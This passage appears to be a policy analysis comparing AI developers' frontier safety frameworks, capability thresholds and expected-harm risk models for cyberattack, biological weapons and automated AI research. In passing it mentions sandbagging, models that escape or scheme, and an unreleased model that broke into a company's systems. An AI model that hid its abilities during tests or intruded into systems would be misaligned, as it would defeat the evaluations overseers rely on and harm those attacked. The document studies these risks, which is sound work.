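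The details still differ enough that the same model could get different verdicts. Anthropic's threshold extends to deploying the weapon, while OpenAI's stops at creating it, so a model that helped someone grow a pathogen but not spread it could cross OpenAI's threshold but not Anthropic's. G42 sets its threshold lower, at a person with only introductory experience of biology. DeepMind refers to actors with low to medium resources and doesn't mention education.

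The baselines differ too. OpenAI compares its model with the tools available in 2021, and DeepMind compares its model with a world without generative AI. For its higher threshold, Anthropic suggests a world with only the best AI models of 2023. That baseline includes GPT-4, while the other two exclude ChatGPT, so an evaluator who uses Anthropic's will find that a new model adds less.

The companies' higher levels cover different events. Anthropic asks whether a well-funded team could use the model in place of one of a small number of world-leading specialists (it suggests hundreds) to develop a novel weapon whose effects might match or exceed those of COVID-19. OpenAI's "Critical" level includes novel threats too, but a model connected to laboratory equipment also reaches it by completing the whole process of making a regulated pathogen without human help, even if the pathogen is well known.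 Under Anthropic's policy, that model would fall in the lower category.

The wordings for cyberattack are further apart. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, set out the texts of three developers.

| Developer and level | What the model must do | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, May 2025 | Significantly enhance or automate sophisticated, destructive attacks, with the exact threshold "not clear at present" | None given |
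| Anthropic, since February 2026 | No threshold | None |
| Google DeepMind | Give "sufficient uplift" with high-impact attacks to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale" | A world without generative AI |
| OpenAI, High | Remove bottlenecks to attacking at scale, for instance by automating whole attacks on "reasonably hardened targets" or by automatically finding and exploiting useful flaws | None given |
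| OpenAI, Critical | Without human help, find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems and build working attacks on them, or devise and carry out a new kind of attack when given only a general goal | None given |

OpenAI's thresholds depend on what the model can do, while DeepMind's threshold depends on what would happen as a result. Anterola and colleagues conclude that a model can meet OpenAI's "High" threshold without reaching DeepMind's. For example, a model might be able to break into an ordinary, well-maintained company network from start to finish and copy the files, with nobody guiding it. It would be "High" under OpenAI's framework because it had automated a whole attack on a reasonably hardened target.

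An evaluator at DeepMind would still have to estimate who would use the model, how many more attacks would succeed and what the victims would lose. If most of the extra victims were medium-sized firms with good backups, and the extra losses came to $30 million a year (an invented figure), two evaluators could accept that estimate and reasonably disagree about whether the harm was severe. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) points out that DeepMind refers to a heightened risk of severe harm without defining either term.

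Both wordings are reasonable. DeepMind's is closer to what people fear, and OpenAI's is easier to check, because an evaluator can build a hardened network and see whether the model gets in. But a government official told that both companies have "a cyber threshold" would learn little about what either company would do with a given model. Anterola and colleagues nevertheless think the two thresholds describe roughly the same harm, and they try to derive a common minimum from them. They see no way to do this for OpenAI's "Critical" level, which has no equivalent at the other two companies.

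For AI research, the thresholds differ partly in how large a speedup they require. Anthropic's includes a doubling of the rate of AI progress that is plausibly due to automation. One of OpenAI's measures, which Stelling and colleagues quote, is an improvement equal to a full model generation in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. If the pace tripled, Anthropic could judge that its threshold had been crossed, while OpenAI's measure, which requires a fivefold speedup, would not be met.

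### OpenAI drops persuasion and DeepMind adds manipulation

The lists also change. In April 2025 OpenAI announced that it would track a capability only if the risk was plausible, measurable, severe, "net new" and either instantaneous or irremediable. Biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement met these criteria. OpenAI dropped persuasion, which the framework had previously covered, and said it would handle it through the Model Spec (its rules for how its models should behave), limits on using its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

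OpenAI did not say which of its five criteria persuasion failed. The most likely is the last, because propaganda usually works slowly and opponents can answer it, though persuasion may also be too hard to measure. Stelling and colleagues likewise object that OpenAI's framework gives criteria for inclusion but does not show how the excluded categories fail to meet them.

OpenAI also created "research categories" for areas that could pose risks of severe harm but do not yet meet its criteria. There are five:

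- long-range autonomy
- sandbagging, which means deliberately underperforming
- autonomous replication and adaptation
- undermining safeguards
- nuclear and radiological weapons

Requiring that a risk be measurable is sensible for a company deciding what to test next month, because a threshold that nobody can test doesn't trigger anything. But it means that a capability can be missing from the tracked list because its tests are immature, even if the danger is great. Sandbagging, for example, has no threshold, even though a model that could hide its abilities during a test would make the results in all three tracked categories unreliable.

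Five months later Google DeepMind did the opposite and added harmful manipulation to version 3.0 of its framework. It said the addition built on its research into how generative AI manipulates people. DeepMind's general method, as METR quotes it, is to identify the main foreseeable paths to severe harm and then the minimal set of capabilities a model would need for them. This method doesn't require the harm to be sudden or irreversible, so it can include a slow harm that OpenAI's criteria might exclude.

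The two companies used different rules for what belongs on such a list, and each decision about persuasion follows fairly naturally from the company's rule. They may have agreed about the evidence, and persuasion probably did not become less dangerous in April and more dangerous in September. Either company could defend its decision without citing an experiment.

### Anthropic's undecided category

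In October 2024, Anthropic wrote that cyber operations "require significant investigation", according to the forum post *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*. In the May 2025 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, it described the worrying cyber abilities in some detail and said they could pose serious risks, but left the threshold and safeguards undecided. Version 3.0, in February 2026, dropped the category. Anterola and colleagues add that Anthropic still evaluates its models' cyber skills, but that the policy does not commit it to adding safeguards at any particular level.

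Anthropic has explained why it rewrote the policy as a whole. The current policy describes a collective action problem in which, if Anthropic paused while developers with weaker protections continued, those developers would set the pace and the world could end up less safe. Anthropic therefore separated what it will do regardless of others from what it recommends to the whole industry. TuttoTech's *Anthropic ridimensiona la propria politica di sicurezza* (2026) reports that Anthropic also found its models had come close to thresholds, but no one could establish whether they had crossed them. In biology, the available tests could neither rule out a high risk nor demonstrate one.

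Neither reason is specific to cyberattack, and the policy's changelog doesn't mention the removal. Perhaps Anthropic now defines catastrophic risk very narrowly, by examples such as "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems", and thinks few cyberattacks would qualify, but this is a guess. About six months after the removal, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was the first model to meet the company's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. A reader who saw only the two lists could conclude either that cyberattack is the most urgent danger or that it needs no threshold.

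Anthropic's policy dropped its threshold for loss of control and later restored one in another form. The first version had a threshold for autonomous replication. In October 2024 Anthropic reduced this to a "checkpoint", which would prompt more testing but no automatic safeguards. It had decided that replication at the level it first had in mind did not justify the stricter standard. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* objected that the new text had almost nothing on models that escape or scheme. The current version has a threshold for "misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings", meaning systems that people rely on heavily, that have wide access to sensitive assets, and that are moderately capable of autonomous action and subterfuge.

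This last threshold is unusual because it depends partly on how people use the model. Anthropic heads the column "Capability or usage threshold". The same model could be below the threshold as a writing assistant and above it once a company lets it review the code that trains its successor. By including usage in the threshold, Anthropic has accepted that a model's danger depends partly on its relation to the people and systems around it. As a result, an evaluator who has only the model can't tell whether the threshold applies.

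### Four revisions of one threshold

Anthropic added its threshold for AI research in October 2024 and has changed it four times since. In March 2025 it split the threshold in two, one for automating the work of an entry-level researcher and one for dramatically accelerating progress. The February 2026 rewrite referred to compressing two years of progress into one. After readers pointed out an ambiguity, Anthropic (2026) explained in April, in notes on the policy's versions, that it meant doubling the rate at which AI capabilities improve, not the productivity of researchers. The two differ because doubling the amount of research may not double the progress.

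Anthropic revised the threshold again in July. Someone had asked whether the threshold would be crossed if AI tools greatly sped up research while something else, such as a chip shortage, slowed it by as much. Progress would look steady, although it would have been far slower without the AI tools. Anthropic decided that this would not cross the threshold, because the steady trend might well continue and the threshold was meant to catch the start of runaway self-improvement. It also admitted that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

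The current text gives two ways to meet the threshold. The first is that Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at up to about five times the cost. The second is that progress is twice as fast as Anthropic would otherwise expect and twice the fastest sustained rate seen without much help from AI, provided that automation is plausibly a large part of the cause and further acceleration seems likely. "Sustained" means over at least three generations of models. To illustrate doubling, Anthropic supposes that computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each improve threefold in a normal year, for a combined factor of 9. A year at double the rate would equal two normal years, so the improvement would be 9 × 9 = 81-fold.

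These revisions look like honest work on a hard problem, and those of April and July 2026 each settled a question that the earlier wording had left open. But the series is also good evidence of how much a threshold leaves unsettled. One company's staff, writing about one capability in their own field, needed several attempts to say what they meant, and the last attempt changed what would count as reaching the threshold. It seems unlikely that twelve companies mean the same thing by "meaningful" uplift without having discussed it.

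### OpenAI starts again

In August 2026 OpenAI said it was rewriting its framework. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, connects the decision to Astra nearing the critical cyber threshold. An unreleased OpenAI model had also broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, but OpenAI said the changes were not only a response to that. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that OpenAI said its models were nearing or crossing thresholds in the framework, much of which dated from 2023.

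On 1 September OpenAI still judged Astra under the existing framework. OpenAI's later statement, *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026), arranges safeguards by stage, from research through internal use to public release, rather than by capability. If the rewritten framework does the same, comparing categories as above may become harder.

By OpenAI's account, it wanted a different framework when models were reaching the thresholds of the old one, which is when a framework is supposed to matter most. A charitable explanation is that people who wrote about distant abilities in 2023 can see them much more clearly now. But this is also when a company has the most to gain from convenient wording. Stelling and colleagues found commitments that had weakened between versions without clear justification, and they note that outsiders can't easily tell weakening from legitimate adaptation unless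 the company logs and explains each change. Anthropic does keep a log, with reasons for most changes, but a vague entry can still hide a substantial one. The removal of cyberattack falls under an entry that reads "comprehensive rewrite".

On balance, GovAI defends Anthropic's rewrite, arguing that honesty about constraints is better than commitments the company would not keep. That is a fair point about promises, but it doesn't help an outside evaluator who needs to know what to look for, because a list can accurately state what a company will do and still leave out an ability that matters.

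### Counting elements and scoring texts

METR compared the policies by looking for nine elements, such as capability thresholds, security for the model's files and conditions for halting development. It found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve policies, conditions for halting development in eight, and a commitment to full elicitation in seven. All twelve include safeguards on release and a plan for updating the policy. This method shows which elements are common, but it counts a vague threshold the same as a precise one.

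Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, which rates AI companies' risk management, tried to measure how much the texts commit companies to. They turned principles from industries such as aviation and nuclear power into 65 weighted criteria, then scored each of the same twelve companies on every criterion, from 0% for no mention to 100% for the highest standard. Two researchers did the first scoring and two others reviewed it.

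The overall scores run from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that copied the industry's best text on each criterion would score 54%. The remaining 46 points are presumably harder to gain, but the gap between 18% and 54% suggests that much of the weakness is not due to immature science, since some competitor has already written something better.

The criteria on finding and choosing risks are the most relevant to the lists. Nine of the twelve companies monitor between two and four areas of risk, and most do not explain why they chose those. Only Anthropic, OpenAI and G42 score above 10% for explaining what they left out. Cohere openly excludes nuclear weapons and self-replication because, it says, studies of how likely these capabilities are to arise and cause harm are immature and often lack a clear threat model. This reason resembles OpenAI's criterion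 that a risk be measurable, and it has the same drawback, since a danger may be large even when the evidence for it is poor.

No company scores above 10% on committing to look for kinds of risk that nobody has yet identified. Amazon, G42 and NVIDIA hint that open-ended testing might reveal new risks, but none of the twelve companies describes a process for finding them. This matters more than any gap in the categories, because a company could accept that its list is incomplete, as the conceptual arguments imply it must be, and compensate by searching outside it.

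METR counts nine policies with capability thresholds, but eight of the twelve companies score 10% or less for numerical thresholds. Most companies use phrases like "meaningful uplift" without saying how much uplift is meaningful.

Small differences between the companies' percentages mean little. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that their scoring involves judgement, and SaferAI helped to write the framework of G42, which came third. Different methods also give different rankings. Stelling and colleagues give Meta 21% and DeepMind 20%, while AI Lab Watch, another assessor, gives DeepMind 20% and Meta only 5%, because it counts other things besides the framework. The finding about unknown risks is much more reliable, since it holds for every company and doesn't depend on how anyone weights the criteria.

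The scoring may already be slightly out of date for Anthropic, because it used the May 2025 version of the company's policy. The current policy requires Anthropic to publish regular risk reports that explain how it decides which threat models to assess. This would address the complaint about unexplained choices, but not the complaint about searching for new risks.

### Longer catalogues and broad agreement

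Academic researchers have tried to be more complete. The best-known attempt is the MIT AI Risk Repository, for which Slattery and colleagues (2024) collected 777 risks from 43 earlier classifications and sorted them into seven domains and 23 subdomains. "AI possessing dangerous capabilities" is one of the 23 subdomains, and most of the others concern things like privacy, discrimination and the concentration of power. The repository is useful for checking whether a company has overlooked a risk that others have described. It doesn't rank the risks by severity or define how strong an ability must be to count as dangerous.

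A catalogue with hundreds of entries can also look more complete than it is. Slattery and colleagues built theirs from published documents, so it can contain only risks that someone had already written down. If the 43 groups of authors read the same few influential papers, their agreement mainly reflects that shared reading. A later update added a subdomain for risks from several AI systems interacting. An evaluator who had treated the original 23 subdomains as exhaustive would have had no reason to look for those risks.

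In 2023 Schuett and colleagues surveyed people from AI companies, universities and civil society on 50 statements about what AI developers should do. Of the 51 who replied, 98% agreed that developers should evaluate their models for dangerous capabilities. The statement's examples were misuse potential, the ability to manipulate and power-seeking behaviour.

The respondents were nearly unanimous, which is rare, but they agreed to a sentence with three examples, not to a list. Someone worried about bioweapons and someone worried about election propaganda could both tick "strongly agree". OpenAI stopped tracking one of the three examples, manipulation, within two years, and ten of the twelve companies in METR's comparison do not name it. Another, power-seeking, is as much a propensity as a capability. To find out whether experts agree on what belongs on a list, a survey would have to ask them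 to rank particular capabilities and say at what level each becomes dangerous.

### What companies test in practice

All this evidence comes from texts, and a company may do more than it writes down. Anthropic, for example, runs cyber evaluations although its policy no longer has a threshold for them. Stelling and colleagues accept that a developer with strong internal practices and a thin document would score badly under their method. They also give an example of a company doing less than it wrote down. xAI committed to sharing evaluation results, then released its model Grok 4 without a model card, the report in which developers usually publish them. A draft of xAI's framework contained specific capability thresholds, but the final version, published in August 2025 after Grok 4's release, left them out. Grok 4 had exceeded the draft's thresholds on cyber evaluations.

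Even a sincere commitment may not accurately describe the tests a developer runs. When Anthropic reviewed its first year under its policy, it found that some evaluations had lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as prompting the model to reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. It thought it was unlikely to have seriously underestimated its models. Outsiders know of the lapse because Anthropic disclosed it, and they could not have discovered it from the policy.

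The policies may also become less informative about testing. In October 2024, Anthropic stopped specifying its evaluations in advance, because its most accurate tests changed too often and fixed ones might miss emerging risks. Its policy instead required an argument that a model was far enough from the threshold. In the current version, Anthropic says it can't give highly specific detail beforehand about which evaluations will determine whether a model has crossed a threshold. This is probably the better way to test a fast-changing technology, but two companies with identically worded policies could then choose quite different tests, and comparing the policies wouldn't show the difference.

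## Risk models: deriving the target from expected harm

Developers could settle many of the differences between their lists and thresholds by first agreeing on how much harm is too much. They could then work out which abilities would lead to more harm than that, and test for those abilities. Anyone who disagreed with the resulting threshold could look for an error in the calculation instead of arguing about what "meaningful" means.

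Koessler and colleagues set out this plan in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*. They define a risk threshold as a limit on the likelihood and severity of harm itself. An example, with invented figures, might be that a model must not raise the yearly chance of a billion-dollar cyberattack by more than 0.1 percentage points. Other industries use such limits routinely. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that would stop an aircraft from flying on and landing safely should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour.

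A developer would set a capability threshold in three steps. It would first decide how much risk is acceptable, then build a risk model, which traces the routes from an AI model's abilities to harm. Finally, it would set the threshold at the level of ability where the estimated risk exceeds the acceptable limit. Decisions about particular AI models would still depend mainly on capability tests, because evaluators can measure what a model does much more reliably than they can estimate how many attacks will follow.

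One reason to derive thresholds from expected harm is that companies seemed mostly to ask whether an ability could cause large-scale harm, not how likely it was to do so. Koessler and colleagues think this can make thresholds too strict, since attackers may lack access to the model or defenders may stop them. Another reason is consistency, since a company that measures the risks from cyberattacks and bioweapons in the same unit can see whether it is guarding heavily against the smaller risk.

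Until risk estimates improve, though, they want risk thresholds to inform capability thresholds without determining them. There have been few incidents to learn from, and the relevant knowledge is divided, since companies know their models while governments know more about attackers and weak points. A company that wants to release a model also has a reason to produce a low estimate. One remedy they suggest is to have separate assessors each estimate one stage of an attack, so that nobody can easily steer the total.

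### Karnofsky's criteria and candidates

Karnofsky tried to supply, in outline, the method that companies had left out when they published their first thresholds. (He discloses that he is married to Anthropic's president and has a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through her.) He proposes that an ability deserves a threshold, or "tripwire", if it meets five criteria:

- A plausible threat model connects it to a risk beyond those society already faces.
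- Reducing the risk to a low level could take difficult measures, such as protecting the model's files from a foreign intelligence service.
- Without those measures, there is a nontrivial chance of more than $100 billion in damage, or a substantial chance of more than $10 billion.
- The description is definite enough to guide the design of a limit evaluation.
- The ability might appear fairly soon.

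The criterion about difficult measures is more about planning than danger. If a developer can easily remove a risk, Karnofsky thinks it should do so immediately, without waiting for a threshold. The damage criterion excludes a lot. He gives the example of a model that is very useful for fraud, where early incidents might lead banks to improve their defences before the total damage became large enough to qualify.

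He arrives at six candidates and sketches a limit evaluation for each.

| Ability | Sketch of a limit evaluation |
|---|---|
| Guiding a non-expert through making and releasing a chemical or biological weapon | Novices attempt safe laboratory tasks of similar difficulty, some with the model and some without |
| Raising a mid-sized state's chemical or biological weapons programme to the level of a top expert team in 2023 | People with some expertise attempt harmless tasks that normally need the best specialists |
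| Making professional persuasion much cheaper for each mind changed | Persuasion experts design an AI campaign and test it on volunteers against traditional methods |
| Raising a mid-sized state's remote cyber operations to the level of the best intelligence services | Cyber experts attempt very difficult attacks on partners who have agreed to them |
| Greatly speeding up the discovery or exploitation of valuable software flaws | Researchers who look for such flaws use the model, and evaluators see whether they find and exploit many more |
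| Automating or greatly speeding up AI research | The model attempts the real work of AI researchers, or evaluators look for faster progress in AI generally |

These are more definite than most company thresholds, because a reader can picture the experiment that would show whether each one has been met. But in Karnofsky's summary, four of the six contain the word "dramatically". He offers illustrative numbers for such terms and expects others to adjust them to their own tolerance of risk.

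The damage criterion is harder to check. Karnofsky and his collaborators made rough estimates for each threat but did not publish them. He cites trillions of dollars in losses from COVID-19 to show what a biological attack might cost, and about $10 billion in losses from the 2017 NotPetya cyberattack. He concedes that the case for very high damage is probably weaker for cyber than for some other risks. He gives no figure for persuasion and says only that the harm to elections seems plausibly large enough. A stricter reader could apply the same five criteria and end up with three or four candidates.

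Karnofsky began with four domains (chemical and biological weapons, cyber operations, persuasion and autonomy) because, to his knowledge, all the major efforts already concentrated on them. He then talked to company teams, government institutes and specialists about threats within each. His method is good at removing weak entries from a list, but because the candidates came from these sources rather than from the criteria, it is much less likely to find a domain that everyone has missed. He says his list isn't exhaustive, names robotics and surveillance research among the further possibilities, and calls for a systematic mapping of all plausible threats.

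### Attempts, success and harm

Anterola and colleagues try to put numbers on the whole chain. They use a method that Murray and colleagues published in 2025 for SaferAI. An analyst defines scenarios, builds a risk model for each, estimates the risk without AI, chooses indicators such as test scores, estimates what AI adds, and combines the results. For each route to harm, the expected harm in a year is

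E[H] = N × P × h

where N is the number of attempts, P is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and h is the harm from each success. The harm due to AI is this product with AI minus the product without it, added up over all the routes.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that criminals make 1,000 attempts a year at one kind of attack, that 2% succeed, and that each success costs the victim $1 million. The expected harm is $20 million a year. A new AI model then raises the number of attempts to 1,500 and the success rate to 3%, which raises the expected harm to $45 million. The added $25 million has three parts.

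| Source of the increase | Calculation | Added harm |
|---|---|---|
| More attempts, at the old success rate | 500 × 2% × $1 million | $10 million |
| A higher success rate on the old number of attempts | 1,000 × 1% × $1 million | $10 million |
| The higher rate applied to the extra attempts | 500 × 1% × $1 million | $5 million |

The split is useful to evaluators because the parts call for different tests, and a model could do very well on one and badly on the other. To predict the number of attempts, evaluators would test how cheaply the model can run attacks with little supervision. To predict the success rate, they would test whether the model gets attackers past obstacles that used to stop them.

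Anterola and colleagues then multiply the added harm by a number that depends on how openly the developer releases the model. The number is 1 for public access through the developer's own servers and smaller for restricted access. It can be larger for open weights, where anyone can download the model and remove its safeguards. The example gives the following verdicts, using invented multipliers and two possible limits on added harm.

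| Release condition | Added harm | Limit of $20 million | Limit of $30 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vetted customers only (× 0.1) | $2.5 million | Within | Within |
| Public access (× 1) | $25 million | Over | Within |
| Open weights (× 2) | $50 million | Over | Over |

The model's abilities are the same in every row. A more cautious regulator would reverse the verdict on public access, and a developer who published the weights would exceed a limit it had previously stayed within. The formula can therefore account for circumstances that a list of capabilities leaves out, as long as somebody can estimate the numbers.

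### A cyber estimate built on assumptions

For cyberattacks, Anterola and colleagues start from an outside estimate that cybercrime would cost the world about $500 billion a year without AI, with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. They divide this among ten kinds of attack, from mass phishing to the compromise of a whole country's systems. They chose the number of attempts, success rates and losses for each kind to make the total come to $500 billion, so the figures for each kind aren't independent evidence.

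They next assume how much Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from April 2026, would add to each kind if the public could use it. For phishing, they assume 80 million attempts a year without AI and 20% more with it. If 12% of the extra 16 million attempts succeed and each success causes $10,000 in harm, the added harm is $19.2 billion. The total for all ten kinds is $67.9 billion a year, which they compare with a reference level of $1 billion taken from Californian law.

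| Release condition | Added harm per year | Range, if cybercrime without AI costs $100 billion to $1 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| Open weights | $135.8 billion | $27.2 billion to $271.6 billion |
| Public access | $67.9 billion | $13.6 billion to $135.8 billion |
| Public access with safety filters | $39.3 billion | $7.9 billion to $78.7 billion |
| Vetted customers only | $0.32 billion | $0.06 billion to $0.63 billion |
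| Use inside the company | Under $0.01 billion | Under $0.01 billion |

The conclusion about public access can hold even if the estimate contains large errors. Anterola and colleagues count no benefit from defenders using AI, and about 73% of the total comes from low-skill crime such as phishing and email fraud, where they think such defences are most mature. Even if defenders prevented all of that 73%, about $18 billion would remain. The central estimate would fall to the reference level only if the assumed effects were roughly 68 times too large.

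The verdict on vetted customers is much easier to overturn. To stay under $1 billion, a developer would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% of what public access allows, and the authors have no measurements showing that any real vetting system does this. They assume that gangs who attack large companies would keep 0.9% of their exposure. A 5% failure rate would not be unusual for identity checks. If those gangs kept 5% and everything else stayed the same, the added harm would be about $1.05 billion and the verdict would change.

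The estimate for Mythos Preview also leaves out the added harm from existing attackers succeeding more often, which the general formula includes and which came to $10 million in the invented example. It counts only the extra attempts. If existing attackers in the three lower skill tiers improved to the success rates that the authors assume for the new attempts, the authors' figures would imply a further $96.5 billion in harm, for a total of about $164 billion. Existing attackers might improve less than that, but they seem unlikely to ignore the model altogether.

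The paper also estimates the success rate of attacks on large companies in two ways that disagree. The model's results on a simulated corporate network give 60%, while multiplying the chances of getting through each stage of such an attack gives 8.4%. The paper reports both figures, calls the sevenfold gap an open question, and uses the higher one in the total.

The most serious problem is that the estimate doesn't identify which ability to test for. Anterola and colleagues calculate that even a model that never completed an attack on the simulated network would add about $49.9 billion of harm, because they leave its assumed effect on phishing and other crime unchanged. With a limit of $1 billion, every model would fail whatever its score on the chosen test, so the calculation doesn't provide a threshold for that test.

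They therefore base their proposed threshold on a test result, and say that the harm estimate "is not a premise of the trigger". A model should trigger stronger safeguards once it completes the whole 32-step attack on the simulated network within a fixed computing budget. They chose this point because no model had reached it before 2026. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had both passed it by April 2026, so the rule would have triggered stronger safeguards at both companies when only OpenAI had a cyber threshold. They also propose higher levels, for finding flaws without help and for breaking into well-defended targets, but give no pass marks for those.

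To prevent one lucky run from deciding the result, the authors' rule requires the lower bound of a confidence interval for the completion rate to be above zero. But the Clopper–Pearson interval they specify has a lower bound above zero whenever the model succeeds even once. One success in ten runs gives a bound of about 0.25%. The rule is therefore equivalent to requiring at least one success, and its result depends heavily on the number of runs. A model that truly succeeds 5% of the time would trigger it in about 40% of ten-run tests.

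### Replacing assumptions with evidence

In their January 2026 paper on cyber thresholds, Jackson and colleagues propose using Bayesian networks to improve such estimates gradually. A Bayesian network is a diagram of linked uncertain quantities. Each quantity has a probability that depends on the ones leading into it, and new evidence about one changes the estimates for the others. Jackson and colleagues object that most company thresholds give a yes or no where a probability would better reflect the uncertainty, and that many don't specify whether the evaluator should imagine a novice or an expert using the model.

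In the invented example, suppose analysts think there is a 40% chance that a model can write expert-quality phishing messages. If it can, 3% of attacks will succeed, and if not, 2% will. The expected success rate is then 2.4%. With 1,500 attempts and a loss of $1 million per successful attack, the expected harm is $36 million, which is $16 million more than without AI. The model then passes a test that 90% of models with the ability and 10% of models without it would pass. The chance that it has the ability rises to 86% (0.36 ÷ 0.42), the expected success rate to about 2.86%, and the added harm to about $23 million. A $20 million limit on added harm would have permitted the model before the test but not after it.

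Analysts can also use a network like this to estimate which ability would raise the risk most if it improved unexpectedly, which is a sensible way to choose the next test. Jackson and colleagues note that engineers already use such networks for rare events like ship collisions and chains of accidents in chemical plants.

But the probabilities are hard to estimate, because data on attacks that use AI are scarce, experts often disagree, and security firms may exaggerate a threat because they sell protection against it. Somebody must also keep revising the diagram, because new test results can't make up for a missing link. Jackson and colleagues propose no specific threshold and leave society to decide when a risk becomes intolerable.

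### Too little evidence in biology

The same method produces no usable threshold for biological weapons. Anterola and colleagues divide an attack into six stages, from planning to avoiding detection, and multiply the chances of success at each. For some stages, they allow for more than one way to succeed. If an attacker has two independent ways to complete a stage, each with a 10% chance, the chance of completing it is 1 − 0.9², or 19%. A model that considered only one way would underestimate the attacker's chance of success.

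There is almost no data to put into the formula for sophisticated biological attacks. They are so rare that the number of attempts is effectively zero, nobody has observed how often a complete attack succeeds, and the number of deaths is hypothetical. Later data can expose a bad estimate about cyberattacks, but estimates about these biological attacks rest only on expert opinion, so the paper gives no values for attempts or casualties.

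They argue that AI help with information matters less than it seems while the physical work remains hard. The difficulty of the physical work does limit how much AI help adds to the absolute chance of success, but not the ratio by which it multiplies that chance. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that planning succeeds half the time and everything else together succeeds 0.2% of the time, for an overall chance of 0.1%. If AI makes planning certain to succeed, the overall chance doubles to 0.2%, a rise of only 0.1 percentage points. But if there is one attempt a year and a success would kill a million people, that small rise means 1,000 more expected deaths a year.

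Anterola and colleagues sketch a rule that would apply once better estimates exist. It might trigger safeguards when a model appears to double the chance of a successful attack and most of that gain comes from acquiring materials, preparing the weapon or delivering it, so help with planning alone would not trigger it. They admit that no one has collected the estimates the rule needs, and that no single existing test is hard enough, independently validated and complete across all stages. A group led by the research organisation FAR.AI is working on the problem for the EU, with SaferAI responsible for the risk models.

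The exercise was still worth doing. The companies' lower biological thresholds are already worded much alike, so refining the wording further would achieve little. Evidence about the practical stages is missing, and funders can choose studies that would provide it.

### A speed test for AI research

For automated AI research, Anterola and colleagues abandon expected harm as the basis for the target, because faster research could lead to harm by many routes, none of which has a precedent. They instead look for a minimum consistent with the wordings of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and set it at progress at least five times faster than the earlier trend for at least three months.

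Anterola and colleagues show that the proposed rule agrees, in one respect, with Anthropic's standard of doubled progress over a year. A year at double speed gives one extra year of progress, (2 − 1) × 1, and three months at five times the speed gives the same, (5 − 1) × ¼. But steady progress at four times the old rate would never trigger the proposed rule, just as it would not meet OpenAI's measure. The rule misses this case because it is meant to be a minimum that every company has already accepted, so the most permissive wording sets the level. The paper also uses an April version of Anthropic's policy, which Anthropic had replaced by the time the paper appeared on 20 July.

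To measure progress, they use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into a single score. They divide the rise in a company's best score by the time between the two models, then compare the result with the company's earlier trend. Mythos Preview scored 161 on Anthropic's own version of the index, 134 days after Claude Opus 4.5 scored 145. That is a rate of about 43.6 points a year, about 2.7 times the earlier trend of 16.4. To reach five times the trend, Mythos Preview would have needed a score of about 175.

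Outsiders can repeat this calculation, which is an advantage over asking a company whether its research has sped up. But the numbers are rough. The paper uses scores read off a chart and calculates the earlier trend from only two models, although its method calls for a line fitted to all of them. The score also can't show whether progress sped up because of automated research or something else, such as more computing power. The paper responds that unusually fast progress would be worrying whatever the cause, because other dangerous abilities would arrive sooner.

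Another disadvantage of the test is that a company would not learn that research had accelerated until it had built the improved model, whereas a test of the model's research skills might give some warning.

### What the calculation still needs

None of the three domains has a working threshold derived from expected harm. In cyberattack, the trigger does not depend on the harm estimate; in biology, there is no trigger yet; and in AI research, the trigger comes from the companies' own wording. This is partly because the field is young. Better data on attacks and vetting would make the cyber estimate much more useful, and evaluators might then be able to work out how much harm a higher score on the simulated network adds.

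The published assumptions are already useful because they show where people disagree. Karnofsky expects banks to contain much of the damage from AI-assisted fraud, while Anterola and colleagues leave AI defences out of their main estimate and attribute most of the harm to fraud and other low-skill crime. Because the numbers are available, readers can see that this disagreement changes the total by up to about $50 billion but does not change the conclusion about public access. They could not work out the effect of a disagreement between two companies over what "sufficient uplift" means.

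Even with better data, analysts would still need a list, because the formula assigns zero expected harm to any route they haven't thought of. Anterola and colleagues chose their three domains because the main developers already track them, so they omit persuasion, one of Karnofsky's candidates. Koessler and colleagues would likewise start with a few important scenarios.

The number of routes also affects how strict the limit should be. US regulators once allowed a risk of 30 in a million for each of three dangers from a rocket launch, and later replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three. If an AI developer counted only three kinds of harm against a limit meant for all risks, it would permit more risk than it intended, by an amount that depends on what it had left out.

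Expected harm can also hide the difference between many small losses and one disaster. A 1% yearly chance of a $100 billion attack has the same expected cost, $1 billion, as 100,000 frauds a year of $10,000 each. Most of the cyber estimate consists of small losses like these frauds, while the Californian figure it is compared with refers to a single incident. Some regulators deliberately give disasters more weight than expected harm alone would give them. Under the Dutch nuclear limit, for example, the maximum permitted probability of an accident that kills 100 people is a hundredth of that for one that kills ten. An AI regulator who took the same approach would need a limit for each size of disaster as well as a limit on total expected harm.

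Someone must then choose the limits, and other industries don't share a standard. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey of the yearly risk that regulators accept for an accident killing 1,000 people. Britain's Health and Safety Commission considered one in a million acceptable for the transport of dangerous substances. The Swiss environment office considered a risk 1,000 times lower, one in a billion, unacceptable for fixed installations and tunnels. Koessler and colleagues think regulators have more legitimacy than companies to make this choice for AI, because the public would bear most of the harm.

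## Controlled tests: how the choice of test changes the answer

Evaluators have to test models now, before regulators choose those limits. The thresholds they test against use vague phrases like "meaningful uplift", so whoever designs a test decides much of what counts as dangerous. A designer who writes exam questions about viruses treats knowledge as the danger, while one who observes beginners in a laboratory measures what people can do with that knowledge, which may be much less.

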